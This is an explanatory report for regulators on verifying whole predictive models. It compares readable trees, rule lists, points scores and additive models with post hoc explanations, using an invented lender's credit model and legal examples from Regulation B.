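# Interpretable models and surrogate models for regulators who must verify a whole model

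## What does a regulator need to know about a whole model?

A predictive model is a procedure, usually learned from past records, that uses facts about a case to estimate something unknown. These facts are the model's inputs, or variables. When they are arranged in rows and named columns, as in loan applications, statisticians call them tabular data. Lenders use predictive models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, insurers to set premiums, and hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of death. By November 2024, 54% of European banks used AI for credit scoring and creditworthiness assessment, according to *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). Some AI methods produce models that nobody can read from end to end.

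The running example is an invented lender that records 30 variables for each application, including income, existing debts, missed payments, age, time at the current address, and whether the applicant's only job is part-time. Its model returns the probability that the applicant will default within a year, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. The model is a gradient boosting machine (GBM), here made up of 800 small decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of four yes-or-no questions that ends in one of 16 numbers. The program adds up the numbers from all 800 trees and converts the total into a probability. A person with the model file could do that sum for one applicant in an afternoon, but nobody can tell from reading the trees' 12,800 end points what the model does to applicants in general.

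This is the black-box problem, although the phrase covers two obstacles. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, applies it both to functions too complicated for any human to understand and to proprietary ones. Her example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. She notes that its documentation indicates a model people could read if the owner published it. A regulator with the right legal powers can overcome secrecy by demanding the model file, but the lender's 800 trees would still be unreadable. From here on, "black-box model" means a model whose route from inputs to output is too complex for a person to follow, even with full access to it.

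### What the review must establish

A refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused her. The official who approves or inspects the model has to answer for everyone who will ever apply, which comes down to five questions:

1. Which inputs does the model use, and does the law allow them?
2. Which way does each input push the result?
3. How do the inputs combine?
4. Is there any region of inputs, even a small one, where the model behaves badly?
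5. Can someone else reproduce a given decision from the records?

A reviewer starts with the list of the model's inputs, because the law explicitly forbids some of them. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of Regulation B, forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. Inputs that look neutral are harder to judge. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes a settlement with Earnest, whose model used the average default rate of the applicant's college. The office alleged that this variable was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, and Earnest agreed to drop it. Federal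 credit rules have since become less strict about such inputs. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the Bureau removed the provisions that supported liability for unequal effects, effective 21 July 2026. Regulation B now prohibits a neutral criterion only if it is a proxy designed or applied with the intention of favouring or harming a protected group. Whether an input is lawful can therefore depend on which law the reviewer enforces.

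The direction in which an input should move a prediction is partly a matter of common sense and sometimes also of law. GARP's *The Rise of Machine Learning in IRB Models*, an account of the European Banking Authority's views on machine learning in banks' capital models, gives the check that a lower income should raise the probability of default. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, provided that it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. This condition applies to every applicant, and the fact that age counted in one 70-year-old's favour is little evidence that it will for another, because in a GBM the effect of age can change with income, debt or any other input.

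The same regulation provides an example of inputs working in combination. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants in a narrow age band and another for everybody else. Age may earn no points on either card and only determine which card applies. The CFPB treats such a system as scoring age if older applicants fall into a narrow band of their own, but not if they share a card with applicants of a wide range of ages. A reviewer who checked each card separately would miss the role of age in selecting the card.

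Bad regions come in several forms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted three kinds in models that predict stroke patients' outcomes: a subgroup whose risk the model understated, a reversed effect for a known risk factor, and an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary cut point. The understated subgroups held 6% to 13% of patients, and the error was large enough to lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

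Suppose the invented lender's GBM has learned to add 20 percentage points to the default probability of anyone whose only job is part-time and who has moved house within the past year. Regulation B prohibits lenders from penalizing applicants because their only earnings come from a part-time job. If 20% of applicants have only part-time work, 10% have moved within the past year and the two facts are unrelated, the model's rule applies to 2% of applicants. The lender refuses all of them, because it refuses anyone whose default probability is above 10%.

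A regulator needs to know whether a model's results can be reproduced. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites the Swiss supervisor FINMA on AI results that nobody can assess critically because nobody can understand, explain or reproduce them. Language models, for example, can give different answers to the same input because they pick each word partly at random. A finished GBM does not vary in that way, but its results can be hard to reproduce without reliable records of which version was running, how the lender prepared the data and what somebody typed. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS scores, so two people with identical histories may get different bail or parole decisions.

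### Local and global explanation

A local explanation describes why a model gave one output, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) of the Bank for International Settlements, consider global explanations more important to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones more important to customers, such as those asking about a credit decision.

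Local explanations are sometimes more useful for regulatory review. *SHARC* (2026), a study of models that banks use for regulatory capital, chooses them, arguing that auditors need to trace individual capital calculations more than they need summaries of average behaviour. That makes sense when the auditor is reviewing a single figure. A lender's supervisor, by contrast, has to approve the process that makes thousands of loan decisions.

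Official definitions of explainability and interpretability conflict. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, reverses the two, though NIST is revising the framework that contains these definitions. A developer told to make a model "explainable" could reasonably submit different documents under each definition. In what follows, an inherently interpretable model is one whose own structure a person can read, without a second model to explain it. An explanation is any account of a model's behaviour, and it is post hoc if a separate method produces it after training.

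SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of three post hoc methods that come up constantly, and is among the most widely used at UK financial firms. It divides one prediction among the inputs. It starts from the average prediction, then fixes the inputs one at a time at the applicant's values while the rest vary as they do in the data. It records how much each step changes the average, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose an applicant is caught by the part-time rule, and part-time work and a recent move matter nowhere else in the model. The rule adds 0.4 points to the average prediction. Fixing part-time work first raises that to 2 points, and then fixing the recent move raises it to 20. In the opposite order, it rises from 0.4 to 4 to 20. Averaging over the two orders gives part-time work 8.8 points and the move 10.8. The arithmetic is right, but the reviewer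 sees two separate harms and can't tell from these numbers that the rule adds points only when both facts are present.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum, to the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and they describe how the full model behaves only for applications similar to the original.

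A partial dependence plot is global. To draw one for part-time work, the analyst sets that variable to "no" for every applicant in the data and averages the predictions, then sets it to "yes" and averages again. For the invented lender, the plot rises by 2 points because part-time work raises predicted risk by 20 points for the one applicant in ten who moved recently and doesn't change it for the rest. Individual conditional expectation curves, which draw one line per applicant instead of the average, would show this split, but only if the analyst thought to plot this variable. Molnar's *Methods Overview* points out that global post hoc methods describe average behaviour, so they may not reveal what a model does in a small region.

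SHAP and LIME scores are also estimates. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared both with the true ranking of inputs in a readable model. On a scale where 1 means the same order, one version of SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its top ten inputs were in the true top ten.

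### Why reading single cases does not verify the model

Suppose an inspector draws 50 applications at random and reads a local explanation of each. The part-time rule affects 2% of applicants, so the chance that none of the 50 is affected is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 200 applications, that chance falls to about 2%. The inspector would need 149 applications to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one affected applicant. If a rule affected only one applicant in a thousand, a sample of 200 would miss it 82% of the time.

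An inspector may also read an affected case without noticing the rule. If she notices it in only half of the affected cases she reads, the chance of missing it in 200 cases goes back up to 13%. Even half may be optimistic, given the two separate SHAP scores above.

The regulator can improve her odds of finding the defect by choosing which decisions to sample. If the lender refuses a fifth of all applicants, the people caught by the rule are a tenth of the refusals, and a random sample of 50 refusals would miss them all only about 0.5% of the time. But this works because the defect causes refusals. If the model understated the risk of some applicants, they would be among the approvals.

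Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone leaves open. They prove that SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values for one applicant depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with her. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other applicants in tiny regions and assign them any predictions without changing her SHAP values. The result holds for any finite number of explanations.

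This statement concerns certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open what a reviewer could conclude with high probability. They say explanations can still be a helpful heuristic for debugging and exploration. SHAP becomes informative once the recipient knows that the tree's depth is limited, though their proof uses about 2^K cases for depth K, or 16 at depth four and over a billion at depth 30. In effect, local explanations support firm conclusions about a model that the reviewer already knows to be simple.

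All this assumes an honest lender. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how an outsider could check explanations from someone with a reason to make the model look good. The auditor has a sample of cases with their predictions and explanations, and to test one explanation she needs several other cases from the region it describes. When there are many variables, those regions are often so small that she would need an impractically large sample. The analysis covers LIME and similar methods, but not SHAP. The paper proposes giving the auditor more access to the model.

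A regulator can get a better answer by asking a narrower question, such as whether a model is sensitive to a given input. *XAudit* (2022) finds that counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision, are extremely helpful for answering this question about linear models. The smallest change that crosses a linear model's decision boundary is proportional to the model's weights, so one exact counterfactual reveals the relative sizes of all the weights. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a GBM, because its boundary isn't straight.

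### The three options

A regulator can require a model that people can read: a short rule list, a points score, or a model that adds up one curve per variable. The part-time rule would then either be visible in the model or be impossible to express in a model of that form. But readability is a matter of degree, and *Methods Overview* would call only the simplest models, such as very short trees, "entirely interpretable", if any.

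A regulator can also let the lender keep its GBM and accept a global surrogate, a readable model trained to imitate the GBM's outputs over their whole range. The reviewer then reads the surrogate, but her findings apply to the GBM only to the extent that the two models' outputs match, which is called the surrogate's fidelity. A surrogate that matches the GBM on 98% of applicants could still differ from it on the applicants who matter to the review.

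Or the regulator can rely on tests and plots without opening the black box. In a recent experiment, Liu and Yang gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the ability to query each stroke model, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. But the AI also reported many other problems, and 60% of those that a program could check failed the check. Most of these were real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. Both the script and the AI's instructions named the three kinds of flaw in advance, so the experiment did not test how well either would detect a kind of flaw that nobody had anticipated.

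## Which models can a person read in full, and how are they built?

A developer who has to supply a readable model for tabular data will usually choose a decision tree, a rule list, a scoring system or an additive model. Trees and points scores are decades old, but programs can now search for the best small model instead of settling for the first reasonable one. Many of these programs minimise the same kind of total, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe:

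error on past cases + C × size of the model

Size is the number of end points in a tree, rules in a list or items in a score, and C is the penalty the developer sets for each unit of size. If error is the share of wrong predictions and C is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point.

### Decision trees

The invented lender's GBM adds up the predictions of 800 decision trees. A readable model would be a single tree with a prediction at each end point, or leaf.

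Most developers still grow trees in the manner of CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all past cases in one group and looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the outcomes. One common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group that defaulted. It is 0 if everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 if the group is evenly split. Suppose 200 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, which gives an impurity of 0.32. Of the 250 who had missed a payment before, 125 defaulted (impurity 0.5), and of the other 750, 75 did (impurity 0.18). Weighted by group size, the impurity after this question is 0.26. CART does the same sum for every possible question, keeps the one with the lowest result, and repeats the process inside each new group. Afterwards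 it prunes branches that add little. Some programs use entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), in place of the Gini formula.

This method is called greedy because it takes the best question at each step and never revises an earlier choice. It can miss questions that help only in combination. Suppose borrowers default 40% of the time when their loan and income don't match (a variable-rate loan with a fixed salary, or a fixed-rate loan with a variable income) and never when they do. If half of the loans and half of the incomes are of each type, independently, then asking about only the loan or only the income leaves a default rate of 20% in both groups. CART therefore calculates no gain from either question, although asking both would identify every risky borrower.

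Rudin and colleagues show this kind of failure on Monk 2, a classic test dataset. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 76% of the training cases correctly. The tree that best balanced accuracy and size had 9 leaves, classified 81% correctly, and was also more accurate on new cases.

Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many candidates. A branch with room for one more question and 17 yes-or-no variables left has 18 possible forms, since it can stop or ask about any of the 17. A branch with room for two levels of questions and 18 variables has 1 + 18 × 18², or 5,833 forms. With three levels and 19 variables there are about 646 million, and with four levels and 20 variables about 8.4 × 10^18. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites the last figure. A computer that checked a billion trees a second would need more than 260 years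 to check them all. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that the problem is NP-complete, according to *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025). No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. This describes the worst case, and many real datasets are easier.

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, a program that finds the tree with the lowest total of error plus a penalty for each leaf, without checking most of the candidates. The program divides the search into groups of past cases that still need a subtree, and keeps two numbers for each group. The upper bound is the cost of the best subtree found so far, starting with a single leaf. The lower bound is a cost that no subtree can beat, based, for example, on the errors any model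 must make when cases have identical inputs but different outcomes. Suppose the program has found a subtree for one group that starts with missed payments and costs 0.11, while no subtree that starts with income can cost less than 0.12. It then rules out starting with income for that group without checking any of those subtrees. When two different series of questions lead to the same group of cases, the program solves that group only once.

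The search ends when the upper and lower bounds for the whole dataset meet, which proves that no tree has a lower total for those data and that penalty. If the developer stops the search early, the program reports the remaining gap between the bounds. CART has no equivalent figure, so a developer with a poor tree can't tell whether all trees of that size are poor or CART missed a good one.

Numerical variables make the search much larger. If 10,000 past applicants all have different incomes, there are 9,999 places to divide them, and GOSDT treats each as a separate yes-or-no variable. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) shortens the search with guesses from a boosted model, which in one test was a set of 40 trees with one question each. The program can keep only the dividing points that the boosted model uses. The final tree is then the best for those points,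 but other points might allow a better tree.

Two newer methods save time in the lower parts of the tree. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that greedy choices do most of their damage near the top, where they affect the most cases. Their program, SPLIT, tries every combination of questions for the first few levels and assumes greedy choices below them. It can then replace the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. SPLIT is over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with negligible loss in performance.

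PRAXIS, a method by Heile and colleagues, aims to find every tree whose total is within a chosen margin of the best. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. For each possible question, a fast routine completes the tree on both sides and calculates the total. If the total falls outside the margin, PRAXIS drops the question. Otherwise, it explores both sides further. The routine sometimes overestimates the total, so PRAXIS can drop a question that would have led to a good tree, but in tests it regularly recovered almost the entire set. A lender could pick a tree from this set that doesn't use age, instead of rewriting the objective and running the search again.

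### Rule lists and rules written by experts

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this example, which predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
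- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

A man of 19 with no record gets a "yes" from the first rule, while a man of 30 with three prior offences reaches the final "no". A reader has to keep the order in mind, because each rule applies only to people whom no earlier rule covered. Every rule list is also a decision tree in which at least one answer to each question leads to a leaf, and writing out each path of any tree as a rule turns it into a list.

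A program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS) found this list. It starts with candidate conditions, such as "21 to 23 with two or three prior offences", which another program has collected from the data. It then builds lists one rule at a time and scores each list by its error rate plus a penalty for each rule.

CORELS can reject long lists after checking only their first rules. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 32% of cases. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, its total is 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. CORELS then tries two opening rules that together misclassify 34% of all cases. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because the first rule that applies to a case decides its prediction. Every list that begins with these two rules therefore has a total of at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36, so CORELS discards all of them. With 200 candidate conditions, that includes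 more than 7.6 million five-rule lists.

The penalty also shortens the search in other ways. At 0.01 per rule, every rule in an optimal list must decide at least 1% of the cases, because removing a rule that decides fewer would lower the penalty by more than it could raise the error rate. When lists begin with the same conditions in different orders, CORELS keeps only the most accurate order. Once it has examined or eliminated every list, the best remaining one is provably optimal. On datasets with hundreds of candidate conditions and thousands of cases, Angelino and colleagues generally found the optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about 10 minutes.

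The proof covers only the training data, the set of conditions and the chosen penalty. Because of the 1% minimum, CORELS will not produce a separate rule for a group that makes up half a percent of applicants, whether that rule would reflect a harmful quirk of the data or correctly describe people who differ from everyone else.

Experts have written rules for computers since the expert systems of the 1950s. Their rules can look just like learned ones, but they are justified differently. A reviewer can ask an expert why a rule has an age limit of 21. CORELS chose the band from 21 to 23 because it lowered the total on the Florida data, and there may be no other reason. Angelino and colleagues warn that learned lists like this one can't guide policy, because they only predict and don't describe causes. To check a learned list, a reviewer needs to see the data, the candidate conditions and the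 penalty, while a list written by experts calls for their reasons and evidence that the rules work.

Models designed by people can be long too. Rudin points out that experts, not a learning algorithm, designed COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts about a person or case and converts the total into a risk. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) shows the CHADS2 score for stroke, which a panel of experts devised. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 0 means a stroke risk of 1.9%, and the maximum of 6 means 18.2%.

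When developers derive points from data, they often fit an ordinary statistical model with decimal weights and then round the weights. Rudin and colleagues give an example in which two variables have weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and many others have weights of about 0.3 or less. Rounding leaves only the first two, even if the others mattered a lot in combination. In one of Ustun and Rudin's tests, which involved predicting who would open a bank account after a marketing call, rounding removed every variable, so the model gave everyone the same risk.

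Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, looks for the best whole-number points directly. It converts a total s, which includes a constant, into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

RiskSLIM chooses the points that minimise the logistic loss plus a penalty for each item with non-zero points. The logistic loss is large when the model gives a low probability to something that happened. The developer can limit points to whole numbers from −5 to 5 and add conditions, such as a maximum of five items. With 20 possible items, that range alone allows 11^20 combinations of points.

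The program searches the possible scores by replacing the curved loss function with flat planes that touch it from below. Because the planes never rise above the true loss, solving this easier problem gives a lower limit on the lowest possible total loss. The program then adds a plane that touches the loss function at that solution and solves the problem again. The total loss of the best score found so far gives an upper limit. When the two limits meet, that score is optimal.

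Standard versions of this method stall on whole-number problems because each round takes longer than the one before. In a test with 20 variables and 50,000 cases, a standard version stalled in its 86th round and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version adds planes while it divides the possible scores into ever smaller regions. It found a good score in 9 minutes and the optimal one in just under four hours. Proving that a score is optimal can take much longer than finding a good one. With a 20-minute limit and at most five items per score, RiskSLIM completed the proof on two of six public datasets and left optimality gaps of 3.5% to 28% on the others.

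Doctors in intensive care units use a RiskSLIM score called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk of a seizure. It has six items, which *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes as the patient's seizure history and five patterns on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Five of the items are worth one point each, and brief rhythmic discharges are worth two. The totals convert as follows:

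| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | about 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% or more |

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before (1 point) and her EEG shows isolated epileptiform discharges (1 point) and brief rhythmic discharges (2 points). Her total is 4 and her risk is 73%. The formula gives the same risk, because the constant in this score is −3, so s is 4 − 3 = 1 and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 73%. If a second doctor decides that the recording shows no rhythmic discharges, anyone can work out without a computer that the total falls to 2 and the risk to 27%.

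### Additive models

A points score treats each fact as a yes or a no. An additive model can follow a variable such as income over its whole range. The general formula is

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp) + selected pair terms

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for the lender is the probability of default. The fixed function g puts it on a scale where effects can add up. For probabilities, g is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The term b0 is the baseline, and each f is a curve that gives the contribution of one variable. A pair term, fjk(xj, xk), depends on two variables, and an analyst can draw it as a heatmap.

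Suppose the lender's baseline is −2.94, which corresponds to a default probability of 5%. An applicant's missed payments contribute 1.1, her income −0.3 and her other 28 variables 0.2 in total. The sum is −1.94, which corresponds to a probability of 12.6%. The lender refuses her because this probability is above 10%. Anyone with the 30 graphs could repeat the calculation.

If every curve is a straight line, so that fj(xj) is a weight times the variable, the model is a generalised linear model (GLM). The lender's GLM would consist of 30 weights and a baseline. It could not give an extra £5,000 a large effect for someone who earns £15,000 and almost none for someone who earns £150,000, unless an analyst had first divided income into bands or transformed it. A generalised additive model (GAM) allows curves. Analysts traditionally built these curves from splines, which are smooth curves made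 of joined pieces, and adjusted each one in turn to fit what the others had left unexplained.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from many tiny trees. For the lender, training would go like this:

1. The program divides each numerical variable into narrow ranges and sets every curve to zero.
2. It compares the current predictions with what happened to each past loan. The differences are the residuals.
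3. It fits a very small tree to the residuals, using questions about income only, and adds a small fraction of the result, perhaps a hundredth, to the income curve.
4. It recalculates the residuals and does the same for existing debts, then for missed payments, until all 30 variables have had a turn.
5. It repeats this round thousands of times, and stops when the error on loans it has set aside no longer falls.
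6. It freezes the 30 curves and estimates, for each of the 435 possible pairs of variables, how much of the remaining error a simple two-way grid would remove. It keeps the best few pairs and trains a heatmap for each in the same way.
7. It repeats the training on several random samples of the loans and averages the curves.

The small steps matter when two variables, such as income and savings, carry similar information. If the program fitted income completely before moving on to savings, the model would assign their shared effect on the prediction entirely to income. Taking tiny steps on each variable in turn divides that effect more evenly between them.

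After 5,000 rounds, one such model contains 150,000 trees, far more than the 800 in the lender's GBM. A person can still read it, because all 5,000 trees for income depend on income alone and add up to a single curve. A tree in the GBM can test income, age, debts and address in succession, so nobody can combine its trees into one graph per variable.

Because of the same restriction, an EBM can't reproduce the GBM's 20-point penalty for part-time workers who have recently moved unless it has a pair term for those two variables. Without one, it can only raise the predicted risk of all part-time workers, of everyone who has recently moved, or both. With the pair term, the penalty appears in a four-cell heatmap. To take an applicant from 5% to 25%, the cell for part-time workers who have recently moved would have to be about 1.85 higher on the log-odds scale. Decision trees don't have this restriction.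 Rudin and colleagues recommend them for data with complicated combinations of categories, and GAMs for continuous data in which variables interact at most in pairs.

### Monotonic constraints

A developer can also impose a monotonic constraint, which requires the prediction to move in only one direction as a variable rises. This is simple in a GAM with stepped curves. The income curve is a sum of jumps, one at each threshold, so if none can be positive, a higher income can never raise the predicted risk. Without the constraint, the curve might rise slightly between £44,000 and £46,000 because a few people in that range happened to default. The constraint removes this bump, but it would also remove a real effect and hide any sign from the reviewer that something was odd about those records.

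Developers can put the same constraint on a GBM. Rudin describes a spectrum that runs from models in which a person can see how all the variables work together to models like this one, whose form is only lightly restricted. The reviewer of a constrained GBM knows whether a higher income raises or lowers the result, but she can't read how large that effect is or what it depends on.

### When a readable model stops being readable

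The sizes of these models differ enormously:

| Model | What there is to read |
|---|---|
| The Florida rule list | 3 rules and a default |
| CHADS2 | 5 yes-or-no items, with 32 possible inputs |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 yes-or-no items, with 64 possible inputs |
| One tree of depth 4 | up to 16 leaves |
| An EBM with 30 variables and 10 pairs | 30 curves and 10 heatmaps |
| A GBM with 500 trees of depth 4 | up to 8,000 leaves |

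A reviewer could see the entire behaviour of CHADS2 on one page by printing all 32 possible inputs with the risk beside each. A tree of depth 4 can accept any income, but it has only 16 possible answers. The GBM's 8,000 leaves are harder to read than a list of 8,000 rules because each prediction combines 500 leaves, and a small change in income can switch many of them.

A single tree can also grow too large, with up to 1,024 leaves at depth 10. Babbar and colleagues cite a study in which people rated trees with fewer leaves as easier to interpret. When the number of leaves was the same, they preferred deep trees to shallow ones, so a regulator who limits a tree's size should count leaves rather than levels.

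There is no agreed maximum size for a model that a person can read in full. Rudin and her colleagues cite a 1956 finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. That limit is sensible for a score that a doctor has to memorise, but it seems too strict for a regulator, who has the model on paper and weeks to study it. Rudin and her colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller model isn't always easier to interpret, and suggest that a loan model might combine several small models, such as one for the length of an applicant's credit history and one for past defaults.

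Additive models become difficult in a different way, because each term stays readable but the number of terms can grow large. Categories are a common source of extra terms. The standard way to represent them, described in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025), is to create a separate yes-or-no variable for each value, so a list of 200 occupations becomes 200 variables. Including every pair of the lender's 30 variables would mean 435 heatmaps. Terms can also mislead when their variables are correlated. Total debt and monthly repayments usually rise together, and a GLM may give debt a large positive weight and repayments a negative one. A reviewer who read only the second weight would conclude that higher repayments make default less likely, but only the combined effect of the two has much meaning.

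Even a very short model is hard to understand if its inputs are. Suppose one item in the lender's five-item score is "credit bureau score below 600". The bureau score is itself the output of a model, which the reviewer would also need to see. If a model contains both income and the ratio of debt to income, a change in income affects two terms, so a monotonic constraint on the income curve no longer guarantees which way the prediction will move. With 2HELPS2B, anyone can add up the points, but it takes a trained reader to decide whether an EEG shows brief rhythmic discharges. To check a patient's total, someone would need the table of points, the recording, and the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's definitions of the EEG patterns that the score uses.

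## What can a reviewer establish by reading such a model?

A reviewer who reads a small model can settle some questions for every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the lender's records. For example, she may want to confirm that a higher income never raises the predicted risk of default when all else stays the same. Tests on past cases can only find exceptions among those cases. With a short tree or a simple additive model, she can prove the property or find an exception by hand.

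### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box in the space of possible inputs. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) defines this box as all the cases that meet every condition on the way from the top of the tree to the leaf. The boxes don't overlap, and together they cover every possible case. Every case in a box gets the same prediction, so the reviewer has to compare only one prediction per leaf.

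Suppose the invented lender replaces its GBM with a tree that first splits applicants by income. For applicants earning less than £30,000, the tree predicts a 22% risk if they have missed any payments and 8% if they haven't. For those earning £30,000 or more, it predicts 14% if their existing debts exceed £20,000 and 4% if they don't. Each branch looks sensible, because missed payments and large debts both raise the risk.

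To check the effect of income, the reviewer compares the leaves in pairs. If a change in income alone could move someone from one leaf to the other, she compares their predictions. Such a move is possible when the two leaves share some values of every other variable. Four pairs have one leaf on each side of the income question, and three of them pass. The fourth pair is the 8% leaf (low income, no missed payments) and the 14% leaf (higher income, large debts). An applicant with no missed payments and debts of £25,000 could fall in either, depending on her income. With its 10% limit, the lender would approve this applicant at an income of £29,000 and refuse her at £31,000.

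This fault is easier to spot if the reviewer rewrites the tree as a table:

| Missed payments | Existing debts | Income below £30,000 | Income £30,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to £20,000 | 8% | 4% |
| None | Above £20,000 | 8% | 14% |
| One or more | Up to £20,000 | 22% | 4% |
| One or more | Above £20,000 | 22% | 14% |

Only the second row rises from left to right. Tables can get large, though, because they need a cell for every combination of answers. A tree with ten different yes-or-no questions would fill 1,024 cells.

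Such faults can appear even when the data contain none. *Classification Trees for Problems with Monotonicity Constraints* (Potharst and Feelders, 2002) gives the example of a bank that bases loans on income, education and criminal record. A client who is at least as good as another on all three can expect at least as large a loan. The paper notes that CART generally doesn't produce trees that respect this order, even if every past decision did. Its test also compares pairs of leaves, and needs only the lowest and highest corners of each leaf's box. A tree with 16 leaves has 120 pairs. One with 1,024 leaves has 523,776, which a computer can easily check but a person can't.

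The reviewer can use the boxes to answer other questions too. The highest risk the tree can predict for a part-time worker is the highest value among the leaves that a part-time worker can reach. If no split in the tree uses age, changing an applicant's age can't change the prediction.

### Checking a curve

In an additive model without pair terms, income enters the sum through a single curve. An increase from £29,000 to £31,000 changes the log-odds by the same amount for every applicant, as long as no other input depends on income. If the curve never rises, a higher income never raises anyone's log-odds. If it rises between £44,000 and £46,000, earning more within that range raises the log-odds for every applicant there, whatever their age or debts.

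Pair terms make the check harder to do by eye. Suppose the income curve falls by 0.05 between two neighbouring income ranges. The same step adds 0.04 in the heatmap for income and debts for people with the largest debts, and 0.03 in the heatmap for income and age for people under 25. Neither heatmap alone reverses the fall, but for someone under 25 with the largest debts the total change is +0.02, so a higher income raises her predicted risk. A reviewer looking at the graphs one at a time would probably miss this. To find such cases, the reviewer can use a spreadsheet to take each step in income, find the largest rise it causes in each heatmap, and add those rises to the change in the curve.

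### The same check on a tree ensemble or neural network

In the lender's GBM, each prediction is the sum of 800 leaf values, one from each tree. The reviewer would have to compare combinations of leaves, and with 16 leaves per tree there are about 10^963 of them. Most are impossible because their boxes don't overlap, but the reviewer would still have to work out which ones are possible. Checking the trees one at a time may not settle the question either, because a fall in one tree can cancel a rise in another.

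Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, studied the related question of how small a change to an input can flip the prediction. For a single tree, the time needed to answer this grows in proportion to the tree's size. For an ensemble, the problem is NP-complete, like the search for the best tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that many kinds of explanation remain intractable for ensembles even when every model in them has a small fixed size.

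Neural networks are similarly hard to check. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking whether a network's output ever moves the wrong way is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type whose units replace negative values with zero. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proved a version of this result. Once someone finds a pair of applicants that violates the property, the violation is quick to confirm, but no known method can quickly prove, for every network, that no such pair exists. Wurm considers it reasonable to build networks whose output can only move in the right direction, which makes the check unnecessary.

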